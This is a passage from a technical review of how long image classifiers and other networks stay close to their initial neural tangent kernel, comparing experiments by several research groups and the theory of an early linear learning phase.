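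Shrinking the training set to save time changes the training run itself. Lee and colleagues varied the training set from 32 to 4,096 examples and found a larger final gap with more data. A measurement on a small subset therefore tends to overstate how long the full run follows its initial kernel.

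## How long the agreement lasted in image classifiers

Few experiments show when a network leaves its initial kernel. Vyas and colleagues give the clearest figure, about 140 batches. Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel of a different network and found that it changed quickly for two to three epochs, then slowly. The two papers appear to disagree about whether the kernel's change ever slows, mostly because they measured it differently. Lee and colleagues trained much wider networks, which stayed close to their linearisations for far longer.

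### 140 batches in a small convolutional network

Vyas and colleagues trained a Myrtle CNN, a plain network with four convolutional layers. At width 64, the layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, for a total of about 1.55 million weights. A ReLU follows each layer, and average pooling shrinks the image. The network has no batch normalisation layers, so it avoids the measurement problem they cause.

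The training set contained 64,000 images of dogs and horses from CIFAR-5m, a large collection of synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. The network used the NTK parameterisation and trained on square loss, with a batch size of 200, a learning rate of 4.0 and momentum of 0.9. The learning rate could be this high because the NTK parameterisation makes the gradients small. It was below the critical learning rate, so an unstable start does not explain why the network diverged from its tangent kernel.

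The experiment compares three test errors at each batch t: the network's, the initial kernel's after the same number of batches, and that of a model refitted with the network's kernel from batch t. Up to about batch 140, the network and the initial kernel had very similar test errors, and the refitted model's error stayed nearly constant. Then the network's error fell below the initial kernel's, and the refitted model's error began to fall at the same time. This timing suggests that the network did better because its kernel became better at telling dogs from horses, rather than because the two training set-ups differed.

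From there the refitted error fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes until the experiment ended, when the network's training error dropped below 5%. The paper puts this point at both 32 epochs and batch 11,861, but 11,861 batches of 200 would be about 37 passes through 64,000 images. It also notes that the kernel must eventually settle, because the weights stop moving once the training loss approaches zero, and it claims steady improvement only before then.

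The 140 batches contain 28,000 images, or 44% of the first pass, which the paper rounds to half an epoch. Batches are a better unit than epochs here because every image is new to the network during the first pass, so the size of the training set does not affect training up to batch 140. With a million images from the same source, the agreement should still last about 140 batches, but that would be less than 3% of an epoch.

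Without momentum, the network would probably follow its kernel for many more batches, because these 140 steps correspond to about 1,300 steps of plain gradient descent at the same learning rate.

The figure is also approximate, because neighbouring test-error readings at that point are about 14 batches apart. They repeated the experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, training a five-layer convolutional network to tell odd digits from even ones at a learning rate of 10. The kernel again improved for most of the training, but they don't report how long the initial agreement lasted on this task. The figure of 140 therefore comes from one network and one dataset. The journal version, *Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (2023), has a narrower title but keeps the claim that the kernel evolves through most of training.

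### Two to three epochs of fast change

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with batch normalisation and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. They measured how the kernel changed but did not plot the network against its linearisation batch by batch, so their results don't show how long the two agreed.

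Kernel velocity was high at the start, fell steeply over the first few epochs and settled at a low but non-zero value. The standard training recipe for this network cuts the learning rate partway through, which could slow the kernel by itself, but a repeat run at a constant rate showed the same pattern. So did a wide residual network, a six-layer convolutional network trained with Adam, and ResNet-20 without batch normalisation.

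They also measured the error barrier, a quantity that does not involve the kernel. They trained a network to some epoch, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of batches. Then they moved in a straight line from the final weights of one copy to those of the other and recorded the error along the way. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends. If the copies have errors of 8% and 10% and the highest error on the line is 60%, the barrier is 51 percentage points.

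Copies made at the very start of training ended up with a high error barrier between them. The barrier had almost vanished for copies made after two to three epochs, so by then batch order no longer determined which low-loss region a network would reach. Kernel velocity and the error barrier fell over the same epochs and were tightly related.

That relationship is weaker evidence than it looks, because many quantities fall during the first epochs of training and any two of them will correlate over time. The timing is also less precise than "two to three epochs". Elsewhere the paper reports that the barrier disappears at two to five epochs, at about one epoch for some of the other networks, and at around ten epochs for all of them. The repetition across architectures is more convincing than any single correlation.

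Other measurements also show that the kernel moves most at the beginning. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) separates the kernel's size from its direction. The size rose rapidly during training, while the correlation with the initial kernel changed much less, and most of the change came in the first epochs. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18 from epoch to epoch on groups of 100 CIFAR-10 images, sorted by how hard they were to learn. When a tenth of the labels were wrong, the kernel moved much less on the hardest images. The kernel's measured velocity therefore depends on which images are sampled.

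### Does the kernel's change slow down?

Vyas and colleagues were partly responding to the idea that the kernel changes rapidly for fewer than five epochs and then passes through a "phase transition" into a slower regime. They found no such transition, but the two experiments differed in almost every respect, and Vyas and colleagues consider their results compatible with the earlier measurements.

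| | Vyas and colleagues | Fort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Four convolutional layers, no normalisation | ResNet-20, batch normalisation, skip connections |
| Parameterisation | NTK | Standard |
| Data | 64,000 synthetic images, 2 classes | 50,000 photographs, 10 or 100 classes |
| Loss | Square | Cross-entropy, the usual choice for this network |
| Main measure | Test error after refitting with the kernel | Kernel distance per unit of time |
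| Readings | Each 10% increase in the number of batches | Every 0.4 epochs |
| Time axis | Logarithmic | Linear |
| Length of run | About 32 epochs | 160 to 200 epochs |

The coarse spacing of the velocity readings explains why only one group saw an initial plateau. If ResNet-20 also kept its initial kernel for 28,000 images, or about half an epoch, the plateau would appear at best as one low point at the left edge of the graph. Half an epoch takes up 0.3% of a linear axis that ends at epoch 160, whereas the first 140 batches take up 53% of a logarithmic axis from batch 1 to batch 11,861.

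Fort and colleagues found some evidence of a plateau when they linearised partly trained networks. For the wide residual network and for ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, the linearised model began to improve only after the network had trained for a certain time. They also note that the kernel starts to gain useful information before the first epoch ends. Both observations fit a plateau of half an epoch but do not establish its length.

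The choice of axis also affects whether the later change looks slow. Suppose a kernel turns through the same small angle every time the training time doubles. It turns through the full angle between epochs 0.4 and 0.8, but only 1.8% of it between epochs 32 and 32.4. Kernel distance grows with the square of a small angle, so the measured velocity would fall by a factor of about 3,000 even though nothing special happened at any epoch. A steep early drop in velocity is therefore not enough to show a transition.

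The velocity of ResNet-20 did not keep falling like this but levelled off. This seems to imply that the kernel moves further in each doubling of time than in the one before, though a more recent experiment suggests another reading. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kernel distance with several different gaps between readings, using ResNet-20, VGG-16 and LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. How the distance changes with the gap indicates how the kernel is moving. While the angles are small, doubling the gap should quadruple the distance if the kernel turns steadily in one direction, and double it if the kernel wanders at random.

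After about 2,000 iterations, Zhou and colleagues found that the distance had the same ceiling for every gap they tried. When they measured it from a fixed reference point, such as the kernel at iteration 4,000, it rose and then levelled off. They conclude that the kernel keeps moving inside a narrow region, which they call the cone effect. Part of the constant velocity in the earlier work may therefore be jitter from the random batches. This would fit the observation in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* that the velocity stays nearly constant for as long as the learning rate is high. Jitter cannot explain all of the kernel's movement, because the longer the network trained normally after iteration 2,000 before its linearisation took over, the better its final test accuracy generally was. Zhou and colleagues also report a counterexample in which the kernel kept changing and they could not see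 two separate phases.

The two papers can also both be right because only refitting tests whether a change in the kernel is useful. A kernel can change direction considerably in its first half-epoch without becoming more useful, and small changes later can bring large gains.

Despite these differences, a kernel fixed at initialisation stopped being a good substitute for either network within a few epochs, and both kernels kept changing long afterwards. The change slows when measured per epoch, but the kernel's usefulness to the dog-and-horse network improved at a steady rate per doubling of training time. Neither measurement shows a moment at which the kernel enters a new regime. The error barrier is better evidence for such a moment, because a barrier that reaches zero does so at the same point in training however time is measured, but Vyas and colleagues did not measure it.

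It is not known whether ResNet-20 agrees with its linearised network for even half an epoch. Its layers are narrow, with 16 to 64 channels, and in some of the networks that Fort and colleagues trained, the sharpness was above 2/η early on. Momentum raises the stability limit, so the linearised network may not have diverged, but the high sharpness makes a long agreement less likely than in a run that starts well below the limit.

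### Wide networks that stay close

Lee and colleagues report much better agreement. Their most realistic test used a wide residual network of depth 10, with 1,024 channels in every layer, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained the network and its linearisation directly, with square loss, batches of 8 and momentum of 0.9. The two models' individual outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close for most of the run.

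The run did not go very far, however. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) point out in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* that the network seems to have reached just under 80% training accuracy, and that a gap in test accuracy appears to open towards the end. A network that stops training early has less time to diverge from its kernel. Lee and colleagues don't state how large a gap would count as a separation, or when one occurred. Even if they had given a number of steps, it would need converting to compare runs with different batch sizes, since 140 batches of 200 contain as many images as 3,500 batches of 8.

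In two other tests, with different architectures and losses, the networks behaved much like their linearisations. One was a convolutional network with three hidden layers of 512 channels, trained on just 128 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. The other was a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 50,000 MNIST digits with cross-entropy and batches of 64. The learning rates were low enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation, and few people use such low rates when they want the best accuracy.

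Width is the most obvious reason for the longer agreement. The network that agreed for longer has 1,024 channels, while the wide residual network in which Fort and colleagues saw the kernel change quickly has 64 to 256. In further tests on 128 examples, Lee and colleagues found that the final gap between network and linearisation shrank as width increased in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

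Vyas and colleagues saw the same tendency in test error. With 4,000 training images, widening the Myrtle CNN first lowered its error and then raised it again, towards the infinite-width NTK's. The return towards the kernel was stronger on SVHN, where they used only 1,000 images and could train networks with widths up to 4,096. With larger training sets, they could not train networks wide enough for this to happen. So a network with 1,024 channels can be close to its kernel when trained on few images but far from it when trained on many. At width 1,024, the Myrtle CNN's error still fell faster with more data than the infinite-width NTK's did.

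### LeNet and AlexNet

Samarin and colleagues ran the comparison on two classic image classifiers at their ordinary widths: LeNet, a small digit recogniser with about 60,000 weights, and AlexNet, which has about 60 million. To stay close to normal practice, they used the standard parameterisation, momentum and weight decay, and tuned the learning rate for the original network's accuracy. They trained with square loss.

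LeNet and its linearisation started from the same weights and trained on the same batches of 32 MNIST images. At the ordinary width, their outputs for the correct class on several validation images diverged immediately. At three or five times that width, the outputs still did not stay close, though they became more alike as the network widened.

This is compatible with the 140 batches of the Myrtle CNN. Individual outputs can differ long before test errors do, and LeNet's convolutional layers have only 6 and 16 channels. The learning rates also differed, and Samarin and colleagues could not rule out that a much lower one would have improved the agreement.

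They also trained both models for 100 epochs and compared their final test accuracies. AlexNet's task was to distinguish ten kinds of snake, using 13,000 training images from ImageNet.

| Network and data | Width | Network | Linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 60 times | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 60 times | 78.8% | 65.6% |
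| AlexNet, snakes | Ordinary | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, snakes | 4 times | 57.0% | 39.2% |

At its ordinary width, the linearised LeNet reached 93.2% on MNIST, a poor result for such an easy task and no better than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Each AlexNet accuracy comes from a single run and 500 test images, so the sampling error is about two percentage points. The gap between the models is much larger than that, but its slight narrowing with width could be due to sampling error.

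Part of the difference in the LeNet results arises because the linearised network has too few weights to fit the training data. On CIFAR-10, it has to fit ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, which gives 500,000 equations, and it has 60,000 weights with which to satisfy them. It reached a training accuracy of 42.9%, against 92.0% for the original network, which has the same number of weights but can change its features to suit the data. At 60 times the width, there are far more weights than equations, and the linearised network reached 94.1% on the training images. A gap of 13 percentage points in test accuracy remained, so a shortage of weights cannot explain the whole difference.

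When Vyas and colleagues cut the learning rate from 4.0 to 0.004, the Myrtle CNN lost much of its advantage over the two kernels. With 4,000 images, the network at low rates did worse than the infinite-width NTK but still better than its own initial kernel. They lacked the compute to train at rates low enough to be sure they had reached the gradient flow limit. They could do so on a small synthetic task, and the network still beat both kernels. High learning rates therefore explain some of the difference between networks and their kernels, but at least on the synthetic task, finite width was enough to produce a difference.

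### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image classifiers, have no comparable figure. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 track their kernels during training, but the reported measurements cover only the kernel, not when a transformer diverges from its linearisation.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with square loss and full-batch gradient descent. Kernel–label alignment rose in steps. It increased by 0.010 between iterations 130 and 145, while the sharpness was falling, then decreased by 0.003 over the next 90 iterations as the sharpness rose again. Two more cycles followed, and by iteration 425 the alignment was 0.011 higher than at iteration 130. Each iteration is a full pass through the data, so these iteration counts are not comparable with the batch counts from the other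 experiments.

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) presents an 800-epoch run of a vision transformer as evidence that the kernel stabilises quickly. The paper computes the kernel on only ten training images, a very small sample, and measures its difference from a fixed reference, which it calls the canonical kernel. The difference fell sharply during the first 50 epochs, and from epoch 219 the kernel matrix looked the same at every checkpoint. This is evidence against agreement with the initial kernel, because the difference could fall only if the kernel changed. A kernel that settles after 50 to 200 epochs may describe the rest of training well, but it is not the kernel that the network started with.

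*Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) describes computing the kernel directly as typically infeasible for language models at the sizes where researchers study scaling. It instead uses spectral position, which takes less computation. This is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, divided by the product of the squared gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights and the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. It is close to 1 when the largest eigenvalues of the current kernel drive learning and close to 0 when small ones do. In Llama 2 models trained on short stories, spectral position fell throughout training, and it fell further in larger models.

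Spectral position cannot be used to tell when the agreement ends, because it also falls when the kernel is frozen. In the earlier two-image example, the kernel has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, the labels are 1 and 0, and the initial outputs are zero. The error is initially divided equally between the two eigenvectors, so the spectral position is 0.5. By time 0.46 only the slow part of the error is left, and the spectral position has dropped to 0.01, even though the kernel has not changed. To find out how long a transformer follows its initial kernel, someone would have to train the linearised network alongside it.

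### The measurements side by side

| Setting | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Myrtle CNN, width 64, two classes of CIFAR-5m (Vyas and colleagues) | Test error of network, initial kernel and refitted kernel | Agreement for about 140 batches of 200 |
| Five-layer convolutional network, SVHN (Vyas and colleagues) | Same | No figure for the agreement; kernel improves for most of training |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (Fort and colleagues) | Kernel velocity and error barrier | Agreement not measured; fast kernel change for two to three epochs |
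| Standard image classifiers, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (Zhou and colleagues) | Kernel distance | Agreement not measured; fast kernel change for about 2,000 iterations, with one exception |
| Wide residual network, 1,024 channels, CIFAR-10 (Lee and colleagues) | Outputs, loss and accuracy | Close for most of a run that ended below 80% training accuracy |
| Convolutional network, 512 channels, 128 images (Lee and colleagues) | Outputs and loss | Close throughout the run |
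| LeNet, ordinary width, MNIST (Samarin and colleagues) | Outputs on validation images | Immediate divergence |
| AlexNet, ten ImageNet classes (Samarin and colleagues) | Final accuracy | Agreement not timed; 18.6-point gap at the end |
| Vision transformer, two classes of CIFAR-10 (Jiang and colleagues) | Kernel–label alignment | Agreement not measured; alignment still changing after 400 iterations |
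| Vision transformer, 800 epochs (*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*) | Kernel on ten images | Agreement not measured; kernel settles after 50 to 200 epochs |

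## What the network learns while the agreement holds

Much of the fall in the loss can happen during half an epoch of agreement, even though that is a small part of a training run. Under the initial kernel, errors along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues shrink first. Suppose 70% of the squared error lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 10 and the rest along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.1. At η = 1, the loss falls by 71% by time 0.23, but the remaining loss doesn't halve until about time 3.5. A network that diverged from its initial kernel at time 0.23 would have followed it for most of the fall in the loss.

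The largest eigenvalues usually belong to simple functions. Take a pattern of values v on the training inputs, scaled to length 1. The kernel matrix gives it the strength

vᵀΘ₀v = ‖Σᵢ vᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)‖².

If v is constant, all the gradients enter with the same sign and their common part adds up, but if v changes sign between similar images, their nearly equal gradients cancel. Gradient descent therefore fits broad patterns before fine ones, a tendency called spectral bias.

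### An early linear phase

The simplest non-constant function of an image is a weighted sum of its pixel values. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that such a function accounts for most of what a network gets right early in training. They measured success by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the network's prediction F reduces uncertainty about the label Y. The part of this success that a linear classifier L explains is

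I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

where the second term is what F still reveals about the label once L is known.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained a convolutional network to distinguish the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. Once the network matched the accuracy of the best linear classifier, a linear classifier explained 80% of its success. A random classifier of the same accuracy would have explained 31%. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because they chose the one that best fitted the network at that step, but there was no guarantee that any linear classifier would fit so well.

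The network kept this linear part as it learned more complicated functions, even when trained until it fitted every example. An 18-layer residual network seemed to pass through further, similar stages, which smaller convolutional networks could partly account for. A six-layer network accounted for 72% of the residual network's success at the equivalent point, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

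A linear classifier can agree with most of a network's predictions even if the network's decision boundary is complicated. The 2019 paper left open why training starts this way.

### Two-layer networks start as linear regression

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, answered it for two-layer networks. Let d be the number of input dimensions, n the width and N the number of training examples. The network is

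f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵣ vᵣ φ(wᵣ·x/√d),

and its units start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero. Training uses gradient descent on square loss, averaged over the examples.

The inputs must have mean zero, no direction can have a disproportionate share of the variance, and a linear change of coordinates must turn them into independent values without heavy tails. Gaussian inputs qualify, and so do many others. The labels can be anything between −1 and 1.

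When only the first layer trains, the network matches a linear model with features

ζx/√d and ν/√d.

Here ζ is the average slope of φ for a standard normal input, and ν is a constant that depends on φ and the data. The linear model starts from zero and trains at the same learning rate. With high probability, the two stay close for every step up to

T = c · d log d / η,

where c is a fixed constant. The mean squared difference between their outputs shrinks like a power of 1/d, both on the training examples and on new inputs from the same distribution. The two may still disagree on inputs that this distribution rarely produces.

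The length of this period is explained by how fast the linear model learns. With the averaged loss, the error in a typical linear direction shrinks by a factor of e about every d/η steps, so little of it is left after about (d/η) log d steps. If every input direction has enough variance, the linear model is therefore close to its optimum by time T, and the network has learnt nearly everything that a linear model can. The theorem does not restrict training after T, so the network can then diverge from its initial kernel.

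Training the second layer adds a feature that depends on the length of the input, about 0.4‖x‖/√d for ReLU units. This feature is nearly constant across well-behaved inputs but matters if the labels depend on length. The table gives the conditions, where α is any fixed number between 0 and ¼ and the "average activation" is the mean of φ for a standard normal input.

| Layers trained | Width, at least of order | Learning rate, well below | Length feature |
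|---|---|---|---|
| First | d^(1+α) | d | No |
| Second, average activation zero | d^(1+α) | d/log N | Can be present |
| Second, other activations | d^(2+α) | 1 | Can be present |
| Both, average activation zero | d^(2+α) | d/log N | Can be present |
| Both, other activations | d^(2+α) | 1 | Can be present |

In every case N must be at least of order d^(1+α), and the width can be far smaller than N. By contrast, Huang and Yau require a width that grows with the cube of N for the training loss to fall to zero.

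A non-zero average activation makes the conditions stricter because it gives the kernel one very large eigenvalue, whose eigenfunction is almost constant. In a wide ReLU network with both layers trained on standard Gaussian inputs in 50 dimensions, the eigenvalue for the constant direction is about 16 times as large as those for the linear directions, which lowers the critical learning rate. Jacot and colleagues saw the same kind of leading direction on handwritten digits.

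### Why the initial kernel is almost linear

The first half of the proof shows that the initial kernel is close to that of the linear model. For the first layer,

Θ₀(x, x′) = (x·x′/d) · (1/n) Σᵣ φ′(wᵣ·x/√d) φ′(wᵣ·x′/√d).

In many dimensions, two random inputs are nearly at right angles, so a random unit responds to them almost independently. The average of the product of slopes is then close to the product of the averages, ζ². A ReLU unit, for example, is active for half of all inputs, and about a quarter of the units are active for both members of a pair. This leaves

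Θ₀(x, x′) ≈ ζ² x·x′/d,

which is the kernel of a linear model. The next term in the expansion is proportional to (x·x′/d)². Its average over pairs of inputs supplies the constant feature, and the rest is an error term. There is also an excess on the diagonal, because an input is not at right angles to itself.

Hu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two kernel matrices has a spectral norm of at most order N/d^(1+α). The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The linear kernel's spectral norm is of order N/d, so the relative error shrinks to zero as d grows. The width condition is needed to average out the randomness of the individual units.

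A bound on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, would not be enough. For a very wide ReLU network with 50-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs and 20,000 examples, we calculate that the linear directions have eigenvalues of about 100 and that the difference between the kernels has a Frobenius norm of about 95. That norm alone would allow an error of 95 in a single direction, which could cancel almost all of a linear direction's eigenvalue. But the difference is mostly spread over about 1,300 directions that correspond to quadratic functions of the input, with an eigenvalue of only a few in each. Its spectral norm is below 10, so the learning speed given by the kernel cannot be far off in any direction.

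In a simulation with smooth units, the spectral norm of the difference between the tangent kernel and the linear kernel fell as d^(−1.26), and the Frobenius norm fell as d^(−0.72). The linear kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/d, so only the spectral norm shrinks relative to them.

### Why the weights stay close enough

The second half of the proof shows that the kernel stays near the linear one until time T. For a small learning rate η, each step lowers the loss by about the squared length of the step divided by η. The loss starts at no more than ½ and cannot be negative, so the squared lengths of all the steps add up to at most order η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total distance the parameters travel in t steps is at most of order √(ηt).

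This distance grows more slowly than the one in the proof by Chizat and colleagues, which was proportional to t. By time T the weights have moved at most about √(d log d), while the first layer's weights started with a total length of about √(nd). For smooth units, this movement changes the gradients by a relative amount of order √(log d / n^*), where n^* = n/d is the width per input dimension. The change is small when n exceeds d^(1+α) and d is large. For ReLU units, the proof instead relies on counting how many can switch on or off, and reaches the same conclusion with a weaker rate.

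Let ε be the largest spectral-norm error of the kernel while the weights stay within this distance. The typical gap between the outputs then grows by at most order ηε/N per step and is still small at time T.

The theorem is weak as a numerical guarantee. For training the first layer, the proof bounds the mean squared difference by d^(−α/4), where α must be below ¼, so getting the bound down to 0.01 would take more than 10³² input dimensions. The theorem explains why the early phase is linear and how its length scales, but only experiments can show how close the match is in practice.

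### The match in experiments

Hu and colleagues trained a network of width 256 on 20,000 Gaussian inputs of dimension d = 50, labelled by a smaller random network. For about 1,000 steps, the network's training and test losses and its outputs on five random test examples were indistinguishable from those of the linear model. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network kept improving. Both layers were trained, and for that case the theorem requires a width of order d^(2+α), which is more than 2,500 if we ignore constants. The match therefore held in a much narrower network than the theory covers. The gap between the network and the linear model also shrank as d increased, as predicted.

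They then trained networks to tell cats from horses, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. Two networks with four hidden layers, one fully connected and one convolutional, again matched a linear model for about 1,000 steps. To see what each network was learning, they split its test error into a part that a linear function of the pixels could remove and a part that it could not. The networks reduced the second part only after those 1,000 steps.

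These 1,000 steps are not directly comparable with the 140 batches of Vyas and colleagues. Each of the 1,000 steps used a batch of 500 images, so the networks went through the training set 50 times. But the learning rate was about 0.01 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue (scaled to match the averaged loss). At the critical learning rate, about five steps would cover the same training time.

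On full-size images, the fully connected network still matched the linear model well, but the convolutional network did so for a shorter time, possibly because its filters were too small. Hu and colleagues prove that a simple convolutional network without pooling has an almost linear kernel if its filters cover somewhat more than √d inputs, where d is the total number of inputs. For a full-size colour image, √d is about 55, while a 3-by-3 filter reads only 27 values. The result concerns infinitely wide networks with one convolutional layer and one-dimensional inputs, so it is only a rough guide to the four-layer network.

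### Linear in the inputs or linear in the weights

The linearised network is linear only in its weights, whereas the model in these experiments is linear in the image, so a network that agrees with one may not agree with the other.

In the setting of the theorem, the linearised network keeps the initial kernel, which is within ε of the linear kernel, so the same bound applies to it. The network, its linearisation and the linear model therefore stay close to one another until time T. More generally, while ηtε/N is small compared with the tolerance, the network agrees with its linearisation if and only if it agrees with the linear model.

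Later in training, either agreement can end while the other continues. A very wide network may follow its linearisation throughout training but stop matching the linear model as soon as it starts to fit quadratic functions. In the ReLU example above, the quadratic directions have eigenvalues about 40 times smaller than the linear ones, so the initial kernel predicts this departure. The earlier network f = a·w·x shows the opposite case. Its output is always linear in x, but its kernel grows from 2 to 8 and it soon diverges from its linearisation.

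The network may therefore have stopped agreeing with its initial kernel before or after step 1,000, when it departed from the linear model. Similarly, the linear classifiers of Nakkiran and colleagues do not establish that the kernel stayed fixed, since a network whose kernel is changing can also learn a nearly linear function. Training the linearised network as a third model would show how long the agreement lasted.

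### When the simple function is a shortcut

The function that the kernel fits first may be the wrong one. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training set but not elsewhere, such as the background in photographs of birds. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed how shortcuts arise in networks without nonlinearities, whose infinite-width kernel is proportional to x·x′. They assumed that the data form clusters, where cluster k contains a share πₖ of the examples and has mean μₖ and variance σₖ² in every direction. If the means are at right angles, the eigenvalue for the direction of μₖ is

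λₖ = Σⱼ πⱼσⱼ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖².

Suppose 95% of the examples share a shortcut and form one cluster, and the other 5% form a second. Suppose also that both cluster means have length 1 and every variance is 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the shortcut seven times faster.

More training does not fully correct this imbalance. In the best linear fit, the weight on each direction has size πₖ‖μₖ‖/λₖ, which is 0.90 for the shortcut and 0.33 for the other cluster. If the variances within the clusters were only 0.001, the weights would be 0.999 and 0.98, so the imbalance that remains after training depends on the spread within the clusters. This result describes the optimum, so it does not require a constant kernel.

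Lim and colleagues also examined two-layer convolutional ReLU networks. In one dataset, a small patch appeared on 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and only 5% of those from 5 to 9. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, showed that the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues relied on the patch. In a dataset of bird photographs, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues relied on the background. These maps are only visual evidence, but they are consistent with the calculation. A large early fall in the training loss may come from a feature that is useless on new data.

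### Smaller eigenvalues later in training

Small eigenvalues can also carry unwanted information. In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Training shows such a model each image many times with different noise. They calculated that, in the lazy regime, this splits the important eigenvalues into two groups. The large ones correspond to general features of the images, and the small ones to the noise added to particular training examples. When N is proportional to d but much larger, fitting the second group takes about N/d times as long as fitting the first. Using ten times as many images therefore delays memorisation about tenfold, and stopping training before then avoids most of it. They also found both groups in networks of practical size whose kernels changed during training, and a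 penalty aimed at the second group suppressed memorisation.

Measurements of spectral position by Nikolaou and colleagues showed that learning moves towards smaller eigenvalues in language models too. Small models eventually stopped moving down the spectrum, while larger ones continued and reached lower losses.

Unlike spectral position, the kernel's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, stays constant if the kernel is frozen. The trace stayed constant when Nikolaou and colleagues trained only the last layer on random features. When they trained every layer, it rose enough to offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in spectral position, so these models no longer had their initial kernels when they reached the small eigenvalues. The learnt features also helped by themselves, since a new last layer trained on them reached a lower spectral position than one trained on random features, in both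 datasets and at every model size. The full models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the plain tangent kernel describes only part of how their outputs changed.

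## What changes the kernel

Small steps prevent the instabilities that a high learning rate causes, but the kernel still changes, because each step that reduces the error also changes the gradients from which the kernel is built. The kernel usually grows most in the direction of the labels, so the network starts to learn them faster than its linearisation does.

### A two-layer linear network

A network without nonlinearities is enough to derive this. Let f(x) = aᵀWx, where the matrix W maps the input to n hidden units and the vector a combines them into one output. The network computes a linear function b·x with b = Wᵀa. Let

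c = (1/N) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) xⱼ

be the correlation between the inputs and the remaining errors. If the output starts near zero, c starts as the correlation between inputs and labels. With square loss averaged over N examples and η = 1, gradient flow gives

da/dt = Wc, dW/dt = acᵀ.

The tangent kernel is Θ(x, x′) = xᵀ(WᵀW + |a|²I)x′, where I is the identity matrix. By the product rule,

db/dt = (WᵀW + |a|²I) c

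d(WᵀW)/dt = cbᵀ + bcᵀ

d|a|²/dt = 2 b·c.

Suppose b starts at zero and the matrix in brackets starts at k times the identity. For small t, b is then about ktc, so WᵀW gains a term kt²ccᵀ. This rank-one term makes two inputs more similar only if both have a component along c. Meanwhile |a|² gains kt²|c|², which strengthens the kernel equally in every direction. Through the first equation, both gains speed up the growth of b along c, which in turn strengthens the kernel along c. This feedback is absent from the linearised network because the matrix in brackets never changes there.

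On the training examples, the new term is proportional to KyyᵀK, where K is the matrix of inner products between inputs. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, derive the same term for deeper networks with mean-field scaling and infinite width. The term appears in each layer's feature kernel, the matrix of inner products of its activations, which is one ingredient of the tangent kernel. One gradient step adds KyyᵀK to layer ℓ's feature kernel with a coefficient proportional to ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6, so the addition is 14 times as large in the third layer as in the first.

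Aligning the kernel more closely with the labels does not always improve its predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin used the updated kernel for ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and found that the update only multiplies every prediction by a constant. This can lower the test error if the inputs vary strongly in a direction that predicts the labels. If they vary equally in all directions, the updated kernel never predicts better than the original kernel with a well-chosen penalty.

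### Alignment in nonlinear networks

*Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) tracked the kernel of VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, during training on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. With ten classes, each batch of 100 images gives a kernel matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network fitted all its training data, the average and largest eigenvalues had both grown more than a hundredfold.

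The kernel also became concentrated in fewer eigenvectors. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its eigenvectors. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, after scaling them to sum to 1. The effective rank is 2 for a two-by-two kernel with equal eigenvalues, and 1.06 for the earlier two-image kernel, whose eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1. In VGG19, the effective rank fell below 10% of its initial value early in training, and the top 40 eigenvalues came to make up over 70% of the total.

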